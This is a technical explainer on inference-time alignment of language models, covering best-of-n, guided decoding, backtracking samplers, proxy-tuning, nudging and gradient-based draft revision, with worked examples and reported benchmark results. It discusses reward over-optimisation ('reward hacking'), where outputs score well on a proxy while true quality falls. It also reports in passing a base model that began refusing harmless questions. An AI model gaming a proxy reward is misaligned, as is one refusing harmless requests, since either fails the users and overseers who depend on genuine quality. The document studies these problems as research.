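So far, we have assumed that the same reward steers the model and measures the result. In practice, developers steer with a proxy reward, usually fitted to responses like the base model's, so it is least reliable far from the base model. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, experiments by Gao and colleagues found that as divergence from the base model grew, the proxy reward kept improving, but the gold reward, which measured the result, rose and then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Researchers call it reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

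Adding a third response to the earlier example is enough to reproduce it. The bad response now has probability 0.899, the good one 0.1, and a flawed one 0.001. The flawed response is worth 0, but the proxy scores it as 2. The proxy is still right about 999 in 1,000 base-model responses. At λ = 0.455, the tilted model gives the good response 48 per cent of the time. Halving λ raises this to 52 per cent, but at a third of the original λ it drops to 12 per cent, and most of the other responses are the flawed one. With a perfect scorer, the three figures would be 50, 90 and 99 per cent.

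Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, in general, tilting towards the proxy is the same as tilting towards the gold reward, then multiplying each response's probability by exp(error/λ) and renormalising. The effect of a fixed error therefore grows exponentially as λ falls. Their covariance formula can forecast the resulting gold reward from base-model samples that have gold scores. But in the three-response example, a set of 100 samples omits the flawed response 90 per cent of the time, and the forecast then leaves out that response's effect.

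Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent and average to zero. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging doesn't remove errors the models share, and reward models often share errors because developers fine-tune them from the same base.

Some errors come from the form of the training data. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses labeled with which one is better, but not by how much. If annotators compare helpful answers only with each other, and refusals only with each other, a reward model would fit the data equally well with any constant added to the score of every refusal.

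### What coverage does to a small error

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a lower bound on the damage that an imperfect reward model can cause. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on responses from the base model. Let T be a distribution that produces good responses, and define its coverage coefficient as

C = average, over responses y drawn from T, of T(y)/P(y).

If T always gives the same response, C is one over that response's base probability, so a large coefficient means low coverage. Regret is the amount by which a method's average true reward falls short of T's. The theorem holds for any method that can sample from the base model, look up the probabilities of its responses and query the reward model. For every such method, and every C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with error ε² and a target T with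 a coefficient of at most C for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²).

The square root arises because rare responses contribute little to the average error. If a set of responses has total probability 1/C under the base model, the reward model's error on each can be as large as ε · √C while adding only (1/C) · ε² · C, or ε², to the average squared error. For the run of 20 heads, √C is 1,024. A reward model with a typical error of 0.001 on ordinary coin-flip sequences could therefore be off by more than 1 on the run, which is enough to make the run look worthless.

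This worst-case result shows that each method fails for some combination of rewards. A particular reward model may still be accurate on the rare responses that matter, but a low error on the base model's samples does not show that it is.

### Why more samples can make best-of-n worse

In the three-response example, best-of-n returns the flawed response whenever it is among the draws. The chance of getting the good response therefore rises to a peak of 95 per cent at around n = 45, then falls to 37 per cent at n = 1,000 and 5 per cent at n = 3,000.

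The upper bound on regret in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* has the same shape. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the reward, it is

C/n + √n · ε.

The term C/n falls as n grows because the draws are more likely to include a response as good as one from T. The other term follows from the n-fold cap, which allows the average squared error on the returned responses to reach nε², so the typical error can reach √n · ε.

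Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n has a regret of about the cube root of C · ε², whereas the lower bound grows as the square root. If C · ε² is 0.01, these are 0.22 and 0.1. The paper constructs problems on which no choice of n beats the cube-root rate. The disadvantage largely disappears if no response is much more over-represented in T than the average. This condition holds when answers are simply right or wrong and T spreads its probability evenly over the right ones, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal in that case.

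Choosing n well is difficult, however, because it does two jobs. It sets how many candidates there are, and it is also the only limit on how far the method follows the reward model's errors. The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It draws n responses, scores them and uses the scores to find a threshold c. It then goes through the responses again and accepts each one with a probability proportional to

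max{0, (score − c)/β},

returning the first that it accepts. The operator chooses β, and c is the value that makes these weights average to one. The result approximates the distribution that maximises the proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance that penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does.

Because the weight grows linearly with the score, not exponentially, no response can become more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as before, where R is the largest possible reward. Best-of-n's cap rises with every draw, but this one is fixed, and more draws only bring the output closer to the intended distribution. With β = 0.05, the method returns the good response in the three-response example about 97 per cent of the time, after around 30 draws on average, and allowing a million draws would not change that. The choice of β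 still matters, because any value below 0.001 would make the method return only the flawed response.

With the best β, the regret is of the same order as the lower bound, √(C · ε²), so the method is optimal in the worst case. The best β depends on C and ε, which the operator usually doesn't know. Performance can decline as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it will not fall below that level.

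The experiments agree with the theory, but the improvement is often small. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model, the researchers tested four reward models on three sets of mathematics and science questions, allowing 8,192 draws. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of reward model and question set, and best-of-n in the other four, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers picked its best β but kept best-of-n at its largest n.

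A simpler modification is to choose among the n draws at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, using another language model as the judge of true quality. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and the random choice reduced the decline. They also derived a bound for best-of-n that does not grow with n but depends on the reward model's largest error on any response. A developer who has tested the reward model only on typical samples does not know how large that error is.

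The lower bound applies to methods without access to the true reward. An exact checker, such as a program that verifies a proof, has no error, so the bound is zero and the remaining difficulty is finding a correct response. When the goal depends on human judgement, the developer can collect new judgements of the steered responses and refit the reward model to them, which reduces its error on responses like these.

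## Guided decoding: reweighting each next token

Best-of-n scores only complete drafts, so one bad early token can waste a whole draft. Guided decoding uses its second signal, the guide, to score partial drafts. At each step, it multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the guide's score for the draft with that token added. It then rescales the results to sum to one and samples the next token from them.

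### The guide that makes sampling exact

The tilted distribution gives each complete response y a probability of P(y) · g(y)/Z, where g(y) is the reward weight, exp(r(y)/λ). For a yes-or-no target, g(y) can be 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest. Let s be a partial response and sa be s followed by the token a. The value function V(s) is the average of g(y) over the base model's possible completions of s.

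Under the tilted distribution, the responses that begin with s have a total probability of P(s) · V(s)/Z. Dividing this expression for sa by the one for s gives the probability of the next token:

Q(a | s) = P(a | s) · V(sa)/V(s).

V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. A sampler that multiplies each base probability by V(sa) and rescales therefore draws exactly from the tilted distribution. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that training with a KL penalty targets this same distribution. In principle, then, guided decoding can reach that target without changing the weights.

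In the coin-flip example, let g be 1 for 20 heads and 0 for any other sequence. If the first h flips are all heads, the value is 2⁻⁽²⁰⁻ʰ⁾, the chance that all the remaining flips land heads. After any tail, the value is 0. Each head doubles the value, so the sampler raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1 at every step and produces 20 heads on the first attempt.

If guided decoding doubles the probability of each token in a 20-token run, the whole run becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, times more likely. Best-of-n would need at least a million drafts for the same increase.

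Rohatgi and colleagues express this difference with two coverage coefficients. The sequence-level coefficient is the largest factor by which tilting raises the probability of any complete response, and the token-level coefficient is the largest factor for any single next token. For a response of m tokens, the token-level coefficient can be 2 while the sequence-level one is 2ᵐ. Drawing complete responses and rejecting the unsuitable ones takes time proportional to the sequence-level coefficient. Drawing and rejecting one token at a time, using the true value function, takes time proportional to m times the token-level coefficient. For the run of 20 heads, the token-by-token method generates about 40 tokens, compared with 21 million when drawing complete responses.

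### Why the true value function is rarely available

Computing V(s) exactly requires averaging over every possible continuation, which is usually intractable, so developers train a guide to approximate it. They commonly have the base model finish partial responses, then fit a neural network to predict the resulting reward weight.

This recipe has the same difficulty as best-of-n with very rare targets. If none of the coin-flip sequences in the training data is the full run, every training label is zero, and the fitted guide doesn't favor any next token over another.

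A reward that gives credit for partial progress changes this. Suppose the reward is the number of heads, and the guide predicts the final count. The guide can learn from ordinary samples that each head raises the expected count by one. Multiplying each token's probability by exp(4 × predicted count) then makes each flip land heads 98.2 per cent of the time, so the full run appears in 70 per cent of attempts. The same reward did not make the run more likely with best-of-64.

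A reward model for finished responses is a poor substitute for a value function. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several guides on a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. Unguided responses had an average reward of 1.8. The average fell to −9.6 with ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, and rose to 5.5 with a guide trained to score partial responses.

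### Two small errors that spoil long outputs

A trained guide will have errors, and Rohatgi and colleagues constructed two examples in which modest ones accumulate over a long response.

In one example, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a sequence is acceptable if it contains no c, so the tilted distribution consists of random strings of a and b. Suppose the guide is exact except that it overstates the value by 10 per cent whenever the latest letter is a. Token-by-token sampling then produces the letter a 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

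In a string of 1,000 letters, this adds about 24 to the expected number of a's, which is one and a half standard deviations. In a string of 10,000 it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, so the guided outputs hardly overlap with the intended ones. In general, an error of ε at each step matters once ε√m is around one. Every string still passes the check, so the error is harmless when someone needs just one acceptable answer, but it matters when the aim is to reproduce the whole tilted distribution.

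In the other example, the guide reports the value from one step earlier. The base model is the fair coin, and each head multiplies a sequence's weight by e, so the tilted distribution is a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time. The guide's scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but heads and tails get the same score because the earlier value does not depend on the candidate token. The output is therefore identical to the base model's, averaging 10 heads in 20 flips instead of the tilted distribution's 14.6.

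Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a wrong guide's error does not grow with the length of the response if the guide happens to be the exact value function for some other reward. There is no particular reason to expect a network fitted by regression to satisfy this condition.

### Backtracking

The delayed guide is still useful because it shows whether the previous token was a good one, but a sampler that only adds tokens can't go back and remove that token. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, lets the sampler delete tokens as well, so that it takes a random walk on the tree of partial responses. From a partial response s, it adds token a with probability proportional to P(a | s) · V̂(sa), where V̂ is the approximate guide, and deletes the latest token with probability proportional to V̂(s). The method adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 for approximate counting.

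Errors in V̂ at partial responses affect how long the walk takes but not the relative frequency of complete responses. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between s and sa equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to P(sa) · V̂(sa). A complete response y has only one link, so the walk visits it at a rate proportional to P(y) · V̂(y). If V̂(y) is the exact reward weight g(y) for complete responses, this rate is proportional to P(y) · g(y), which gives the tilted distribution.

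For the run of 20 heads, suppose the guide detects a tail one step late, except at the last flip, where the check is exact. Without deletion, the sampler reaches a dead end after its first tail, so it completes the run in only about one attempt in half a million. From a run of heads, VGB adds a head, adds a tail or deletes a head with equal probability, and after a tail it always deletes. It reaches 20 heads after an average of about 780 additions and deletions.

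Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB comes as close to the tilted distribution as desired if the guide is within a constant factor of the true value everywhere and the exact reward is available at the end. The number of moves grows roughly as m³ in the basic version and m² in an improved one, where m is the number of tokens in the response. For 1,000 tokens, m² is a million, whereas ordinary generation takes a thousand steps.

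They also prove a weaker guarantee that does not require the exact final reward and holds for guides that are accurate only on average. VGB then gives most of the target's typical responses a probability not much lower than the target does, so best-of-n can select among VGB's outputs. In this proof, the number of moves grows as m⁵.

The experiments were small. In one, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a language model to write balanced brackets, with round brackets much rarer than square ones, then asked it to complete a sequence that began with 16 round brackets. None of the settings they tried for two competing methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. On a Python task with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared the lengths of valid test cases with the intended distribution. The error was 70 for VGB and 92 for token-by-token guidance, while the two methods were about equal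 on two other measures. They acknowledge that these benefits mostly required extra computation.

### How good a guide has to be

Other methods cannot avoid this dependence on the guide. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) studied every method that draws next steps from the base model and uses a guide to score partial responses. A step can be a token or a sentence. They measured success by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

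Suppose the only condition on the guide's accuracy is that its score changes by at most a factor of L from one step to the next. In the worst case, any method that comes within one third of the target distribution takes time at least on the order of L^(2m/3), where m is now the number of steps. The time grows exponentially with the length of the response because the guide's scores may not be useful until late in the draft.

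A better guide reduces the base of the exponential. The true value of a partial response equals the average value after one more step, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The Bellman error measures how far a guide departs from this equation. If the two sides differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε, the lower bound for m steps becomes (1 + ε)^(2m/3). Over 1,000 steps, this is about 4 × 10²⁷ with an error of 10 per cent and about 2 with an error of 0.1 per cent. To avoid exponential growth, the error per step must shrink in proportion to 1/m. Zhu and Lu prove that this is also sufficient for methods whose computation is polynomial in the length.

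This is consistent with the guarantee for VGB, which allows a constant error, because the two results measure error differently. Zhu and Lu limit the error that each step adds, and 1,000 errors of 10 per cent in the same direction would leave the guide wrong by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰. Rohatgi and colleagues limit the total error at every partial response, which excludes such cases.

Particle filtering, a parallel alternative to backtracking, extends many partial drafts at once. After each step, it copies the drafts whose scores have risen and drops those whose scores have fallen. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that a number of drafts proportional to m² is enough if the guide is reasonably accurate on average and the token-level coverage coefficient is limited. Because the drafts run in parallel, the elapsed time grows only in proportion to m.

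They also prove a limit for methods that choose which drafts to keep without using scores from later steps. Even if the guide is always within a constant factor of the true value, the number of drafts must grow with the length m, at least about as fast as log m/log log m, whereas a single draft is enough with a perfect guide.

Golowich and colleagues found that these error measures did not predict accuracy on mathematics problems. They used a small Qwen2.5 model to generate solutions and a 7-billion-parameter model to score partial ones. With 32 drafts, particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of MATH500 problems. But when they made the guide's scores sharper or flatter on ten of these problems, accuracy was often higher with the guide further from the true value function. They suspect that sharper scores eliminate more wrong partial solutions but also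 some correct ones, which would distort the distribution but would not matter if one correct answer is enough. The exponential bounds, which concern reproducing a whole distribution, may therefore be too pessimistic for problems with many acceptable solutions.

### Tuned models as guides

Instead of training a value function, one can extract a guide from a model that someone has already tuned. Rearranging the formula for the next token gives

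Q(a | s)/P(a | s) = V(sa)/V(s).

If training has moved a model from P to the tilted distribution Q, dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the untuned model's recovers the guidance that produces the change. The ratio from a small tuned model and its untuned version can then guide a larger model.

Liu and colleagues introduced this kind of combination in 2021 as decoding-time experts, or DExperts. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) applies it to instruction-following under the name proxy-tuning. At each step, the method takes the large model's logits, adds those of a small tuned model and subtracts those of the same small model before tuning. This multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small model's tuned probability to its untuned one. The method would be exact if the large and small models had the same value ratios, but a large model may finish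 a partial response differently from a small one.

Proxy-tuning with a pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models as the guide closed 91 per cent of the average gap between the 13-billion-parameter base model and its tuned chat version, and 88 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model. Proxy-tuning also did better than the small tuned model alone on every measure except one, where the difference was 0.1 points.

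Adding logits requires the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting the models' predictions to bytes. With this method, two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models guided the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the combination consistently outperformed both the large base model and the small tuned one.

### How few tokens change

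Tuned models often agree with their base models on most tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured how much the base and trained models' next-token distributions differed at each position in the trained models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. The difference was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for the DAPO training method and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. Fine-tuning on example responses changed a substantially larger share of positions.

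The team then swapped tokens between the models. Putting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions gradually recovered the gain from training, and putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions brought performance back down to the base level. At the positions that changed most, training mainly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible candidates.

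*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) bases a decoding method on this sparsity. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small tuned model then writes one word, and the base model resumes. The base model's uncertainty is a useful signal because its disagreements with tuned models are concentrated where it is uncertain. A threshold of 0.5 would trigger intervention at about 11 per cent of positions, including more than 80 per cent of the positions where the tuned model's first choice was outside the base model's top three.

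The researchers tested the method on 11 sets of reasoning and general-knowledge questions, with instructions but no worked examples. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Base model and guide | Base alone | Guide alone | Combined | Tuned version of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b with 7b-chat | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27b with 2b-it | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7b with 1b-it | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

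In most cases, the guide supplied only about 10 per cent of the final tokens. For Gemma, Fei and colleagues report that replacing 5 per cent of the tokens recovered 93 per cent of the large tuned model's performance.

Guiding a small share of tokens can still amount to a large change in probability. Suppose the guide intervenes on 5 per cent of a 300-token answer, or 15 tokens, and only where the base model gives every token a probability below 0.3. The chance that the base model would make the same 15 choices is then less than 0.3¹⁵, or about one in 70 million. However, the base model may have many other ways to begin and organise a good answer.

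The threshold also determines whether the guide intervenes at all. The coin-flip model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.5 at every step, so a guide that always writes heads would never intervene at a threshold of 0.4 and would write all 20 tokens at 0.6.

### What the guide supplies

The guide can write part of the answer itself, so a high combined score does not show that the base model was capable of the behaviour. Comparing the combined score with the guide's score alone is a useful check. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the small Gemma guide scored 92.2 per cent both alone and combined with the large base model, so the large model added nothing to the score. On the harder GSM8K problems, the guide scored 63.8 per cent alone and 74.6 per cent combined with the large model.

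In other cases the base model clearly supplied most of the ability. One task is to join the last letters of several words. Gemma-2-27b solved 6.7 per cent of these problems and the small guide 4.7 per cent, but together they solved 86.0 per cent, slightly more than the large tuned model. Most of the guide's words in these experiments were formatting or transitions, such as the openings of step-by-step solutions, while the base model wrote most of the content. The base model's low score therefore reflects how it responds to a bare instruction more than whether it can work out the letters. On the same task, OLMo-7b, its guide, the two combined and the tuned version of OLMo-7b all scored zero.

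Varying the size of each model supports the same conclusion. Enlarging only the Gemma base model brought substantial gains, whereas enlarging only the guide added little. Even a weak guide from another model family helped. Gemma-2-27b scored 6.7 per cent on GSM8K by itself and 65.3 per cent when guided by Llama-2-7b-chat, which scored 25.5 per cent alone.

An ordinary prompt could achieve much of the improvement that the guide did. Fei and colleagues also tested the base models without a guide, using a prompt with three worked examples. Gemma-2-27b's average rose from 12.4 to 59.8 per cent, about four fifths of the improvement from nudging. For Llama-2-70b, the prompt achieved somewhat more than half of the improvement. For OLMo-7b, it lowered the average to 16.2 per cent because the model began to refuse harmless questions. A base model's score without examples in the prompt can therefore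 greatly understate what it can do.

Hu and colleagues' guide is a value model that reweights the base model's ten most likely tokens but cannot write text of its own. It acts only when entropy, a measure of how widely the base model spreads its probability across tokens, is above a threshold. It cannot make a token outside the top ten more likely, however highly it would score that token.

Performance usually peaked when the guide acted on 20 to 80 per cent of tokens, and acting on more sometimes made responses worse. Guiding 20 to 40 per cent of tokens was enough for Qwen3 base models to match or exceed the officially tuned versions on most benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the 4-billion-parameter base model had an average reward of 2.4, the tuned version 10.1 and the guided base model 11.1.

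Llama-3.2-3B did less well. Guidance raised its average on the same benchmark from −12.5 to 1.4, closing about 59 per cent of the gap to the tuned version's 11.1. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the base model, which repeated itself and copied the prompt more than Qwen3 did. On safety, guidance closed only about half of the gap for the 3-billion-parameter model when GPT-4o judged 100 responses to harmful requests, although Hu and colleagues describe the guided Llama models as equal to the tuned ones.

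The Qwen3 base models may have started close to the desired behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, the unguided 4-billion-parameter base model refuses to help with hacking, with the phrase "As an AI language model programmed by OpenAI". This suggests that its training data included assistant-style refusals. If so, the guide only had to make an existing kind of response more frequent.

The method leaves the base model's weights unchanged but requires a trained value model. For the main comparisons, the developers trained one as large as the base model on about 117,000 prompt–response pairs. They estimate that guiding every token takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation, and guiding 20 per cent of tokens about twice as much.

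### When a guide gets in the way

A guide can also damage abilities the base model already has. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, tested general-purpose guides on specialised fine-tuned models by blending the two models' next-token probabilities. Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, answered 79.0 per cent of GSM8K problems correctly by itself, but only 27.7 per cent with Qwen3-8B as the guide.

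The reasoning was mostly still correct, and the right answer appeared somewhere in 85 per cent of the wrong outputs. Mathstral had finished, but the guide gave little probability to the stop token, which ends a response, so the text continued and the scorer took a later number as the answer. Part of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from how the benchmark extracts answers. With three other guides, accuracy was between 75.8 and 76.5 per cent, although two of them suppressed the stop token just as often as Qwen3-8B did, so the suppression rate alone was a poor predictor of the fall.

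Guides that act only at uncertain positions have a further limit, which Gan and colleagues raise in connection with safety. A specialised model may produce harmful text with high confidence, and these guides will leave that text unchanged. Training can change confident predictions too. In *Sparse but Critical*, the positions that DAPO changed most included some where the base model had been confident.

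## Revising a first draft

An operator can also let the base model finish a response and then edit it. Yuan and colleagues' method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), edits the response by following the gradient of the reward model, which shows how a small change in any input would affect the score. For a draft of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, a single gradient estimates the effect of ten million one-token substitutions, whereas best-of-n uses only the scores. The edited text need not match any draft, so the n-fold cap does not apply, and Yuan and colleagues present SEA as a way past the limits of the base model. Other methods, which need no reward gradient, resample parts of a draft to favour text that is more probable under the base model.

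### Soft tokens and energy

Gradients require inputs that can change by small amounts, but no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses soft tokens. Each position in the text holds a logit for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single word. Softmax turns these logits into a mixture, such as 60 per cent "cat" and 40 per cent "dog". The network then receives an average of the two words' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside it, weighted in the same proportions.

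The method also needs an energy, a number that is low for good text. For the tilted distribution, this is

E(y) = −log P(y | x) − r(x, y)/λ.

The tilted probability of y is then exp(−E(y)) divided by a constant. The first term penalises text that is improbable under the base model, and the second rewards a high score. Each editing step changes the logits y according to

new y = y − η · ∇E(y) + noise,

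where η is the step size. The gradient ∇E points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the energy. Without noise, the text would slide to a nearby low point and stay there. With the right amount of noise, the procedure is known as Langevin dynamics, and in the long run it visits each region in proportion to exp(−E).

(The formulas that Yuan and colleagues print give the energy the opposite sign but still subtract its gradient. Taken literally, they would lower the reward. Some of the formulas in *COLD Decoding* have the same slip.)

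Qin and colleagues applied COLD to GPT-2, running 2,000 steps per text and adding noise that shrank in stages. COLD suits tasks whose requirements concern a whole passage, such as writing the middle sentence of a story whose ending is fixed. When the task was to include a given set of words, COLD's texts contained 94.5 per cent of them, compared with 91.0 per cent for a search method designed for this. However, human raters found COLD's texts less fluent, scoring them 2.07 out of 3, compared with 2.53 for the search method.

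*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced a variant called MuCoLa, which moves token embeddings instead of logits. Embeddings are much shorter than lists of logits covering the whole vocabulary, so longer texts fit in memory. After every step, MuCoLa replaces each vector with the nearest embedding of a real token. In early experiments without this replacement, most of the low-energy solutions were garbled text. Inputs that correspond to no sensible sentence can still score well, and a method that follows gradients will find them.

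### How SEA edits a draft

SEA uses a general reward model in place of COLD's task-specific constraints. The base model first generates a draft, and SEA starts from the logits that produced each token. At each step, both models receive the single most likely token at every position, but SEA computes the gradient as if they had received the soft mixture of tokens, an approximation called a straight-through estimator. SEA updates all positions at once, and the main experiments used four parallel chains of these updates.

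After the last step, SEA turns the logits back into text. At each position, it uses the edited logits to choose among the base model's k most likely tokens. Yuan and colleagues set k to 10 for safety and truthfulness and to 1,000 for mathematics. The number of positions cannot change during editing, so the text may repeat itself or stop mid-sentence. SEA therefore prompts the base model to rewrite the text fluently while keeping its meaning.

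The filter restricts a long text only loosely. A string of 50 tokens can pass the filter with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵ if each token is among the ten most likely but has a probability of only 5 per cent. The rewrite is a more important limit, because the user receives an ordinary output of the base model, given a prompt that contains the edited draft.

On AdvBench's harmful requests, SEA sharply reduced the share of harmful responses. The table gives the rates in per cent.

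| Base model | Unsteered | Best-of-64 | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 66.0 | 43.9 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 50.8 | 28.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 14.4 | 8.9 | 3.9 |

These models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and even the smallest gave a harmless answer about a third of the time. The running time was similar to that of best-of-n. With the 8-billion-parameter model, four chains of 50 steps took 9.2 seconds per response, compared with 7.3 seconds for best-of-64.

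SEA had less of an advantage on other tasks. With either SEA or best-of-64, the 1-billion-parameter base model truthfully answered 78 of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 200 GSM8K problems, the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model scored 58 per cent with SEA and 57 per cent with best-of-64. On the harder MATH problems, SEA raised accuracy from 27.5 to 32 per cent, while best-of-64 lowered it to 16 per cent despite raising the average reward, an example of reward over-optimisation.

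### When the gradient gives a direction

In the coin-flip example, let qᵢ be the share of heads in the soft token at position i. If the reward counts heads, its natural extension to soft tokens is the sum of the qᵢ. Increasing any qᵢ raises the reward by the same amount whatever the other positions hold, so the gradient pushes every tail towards heads. The base model gives every sequence the same probability, so it does not counteract this. Any draft can therefore reach 20 heads, even one that starts with none. The same reward did not help best-of-64 on this target.

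Suppose that only a complete run of 20 heads earns a reward. The natural extension is the product q₁ · q₂ · … · q₂₀, and the slope at any position is the product of the other 19 values. When every token is definitely heads or definitely tails, this slope is 1 if the other 19 are all heads and 0 otherwise. Only drafts with at most one tail therefore give the method a nonzero slope to follow, and these are 21 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, or about one in 50,000. Starting with every position at one half doesn't help much, because the slope is then about two millionths.

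A trained reward model usually falls between these cases, because it gives partial credit to text that resembles a good answer. A program that only checks whether the final answer is correct has no gradient. How far gradient-based revision can move a draft therefore depends on whether scores improve steadily from the draft to the target, which the base model's probabilities cannot show.

### Whether the starting draft matters

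In theory, the draft should not affect the final distribution. A random walk converges to the target distribution from any starting point if it can get from any state to any other, leaves that distribution unchanged, and does not cycle at regular intervals. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that samples from the base model end up following the tilted distribution after noisy gradient steps on the energy. The theorem assumes that the language model accepts continuous inputs and that the process runs forever in infinitely small steps.

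The guarantee fails for text because text consists of discrete tokens. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) showed that neither COLD nor MuCoLa converges to its intended distribution, however long it runs. COLD's walk covers the whole continuous space, so its long-run behaviour depends on the energy between real tokens as well as at them. Suppose two tokens, heads and tails, have equal energy, but there is a deep dip in energy right beside heads. The walk will spend most of its time in the dip, where points decode to heads, so the output will be heads far too often.

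Du and colleagues tested whether these samplers reach the correct distribution, using a toy model with two possible tokens for which they could calculate it. COLD's long-run distribution was far from the correct one. MuCoLa's came close for some step sizes but never matched it. Adding a standard test that accepts or rejects each proposed move can restore the guarantee of convergence to the correct distribution, and their corrected samplers generally produced more fluent text that met the constraints better. SEA builds on COLD's implementation and has the same problem. It also departs further from the theory by replacing the plain gradient step with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate.

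In practice, SEA also runs fewer steps than it needs to converge, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They start from the draft because sampling from random noise converges slowly. They report that the reward levels off after about 30 steps on safety prompts and 80 on mathematics. However, the reward would also level off if the chain had settled at an energy minimum near the draft, so a flat reward does not show that the result no longer depends on its starting point.

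Earlier experiments gave mixed evidence on how much the starting point matters. Qin and colleagues, using up to 2,000 steps, and Kumar and colleagues, using up to 250, found that it made little difference. But in COLD's story-rewriting test, a rival method that changed one real token at a time tended to stay near the original ending, keeping much more of the old wording than COLD did. Its endings also fitted the new story less well.

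Yuan and colleagues tested the effect directly by replacing the draft's logits with random noise. In another variant, they kept the draft but removed the reward from the energy. The table shows the results for the 1-billion-parameter base model, as percentages, with one chain and with four.

| Version of SEA | Harmful, 1 chain | Harmful, 4 chains | Truthful, 1 chain | Truthful, 4 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
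| Starting from the draft | 13.7 | 5.6 | 69 | 78 |
| Starting from noise | 11.7 | 4.0 | 70 | 70 |
| Draft, no reward | 31.2 | 19.6 | 72 | 70 |

Random starts did slightly better than starting from the draft on AdvBench. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the draft there is often harmful and has a very low reward, which makes a good region harder to reach. The average rewards do not fit this explanation well, because they were lower from random starts with both one chain and four. The improvement with four chains was also only eight of the 520 requests.

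On TruthfulQA, random starts scored eight percentage points lower than starting from the draft with four chains, and one point higher with a single chain. These differences are uncertain with 100 questions. The average reward is clearer evidence for starting from the draft, which scored about 1.5 points better with four chains and 1.8 better with one. This would make sense if the draft usually contains most of a usable answer.

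Much of SEA's effect on AdvBench does not depend on following the reward. With a single chain, the version without the reward cut the harmful rate from 66 to 31 per cent, about two thirds of the full method's reduction. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the random walk exploring more responses. The filter and the final rewrite could also have contributed, and none of the variants removed them.

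### A less favourable retest

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, compared SEA with their own method, GGRO, on instruction-tuned Llama models. Their safety test forced each response to begin as if the model were agreeing to a harmful request. Yuan and colleagues had run a similar test on 50 requests and reported that an instruction-tuned model with SEA never gave a harmful answer, however long the forced opening was. Yuan and colleagues argued that this was because SEA edits every position at once, whereas best-of-n can only sample continuations of the opening.

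The retest did not reproduce that result. A Gemini model scored the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 10. Harmful answers and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, are in per cent.

| Test and base model | Unsteered | Best-of-64 | SEA | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 8B | 54.0 | 34.3 | 42.2 | 26.2 |
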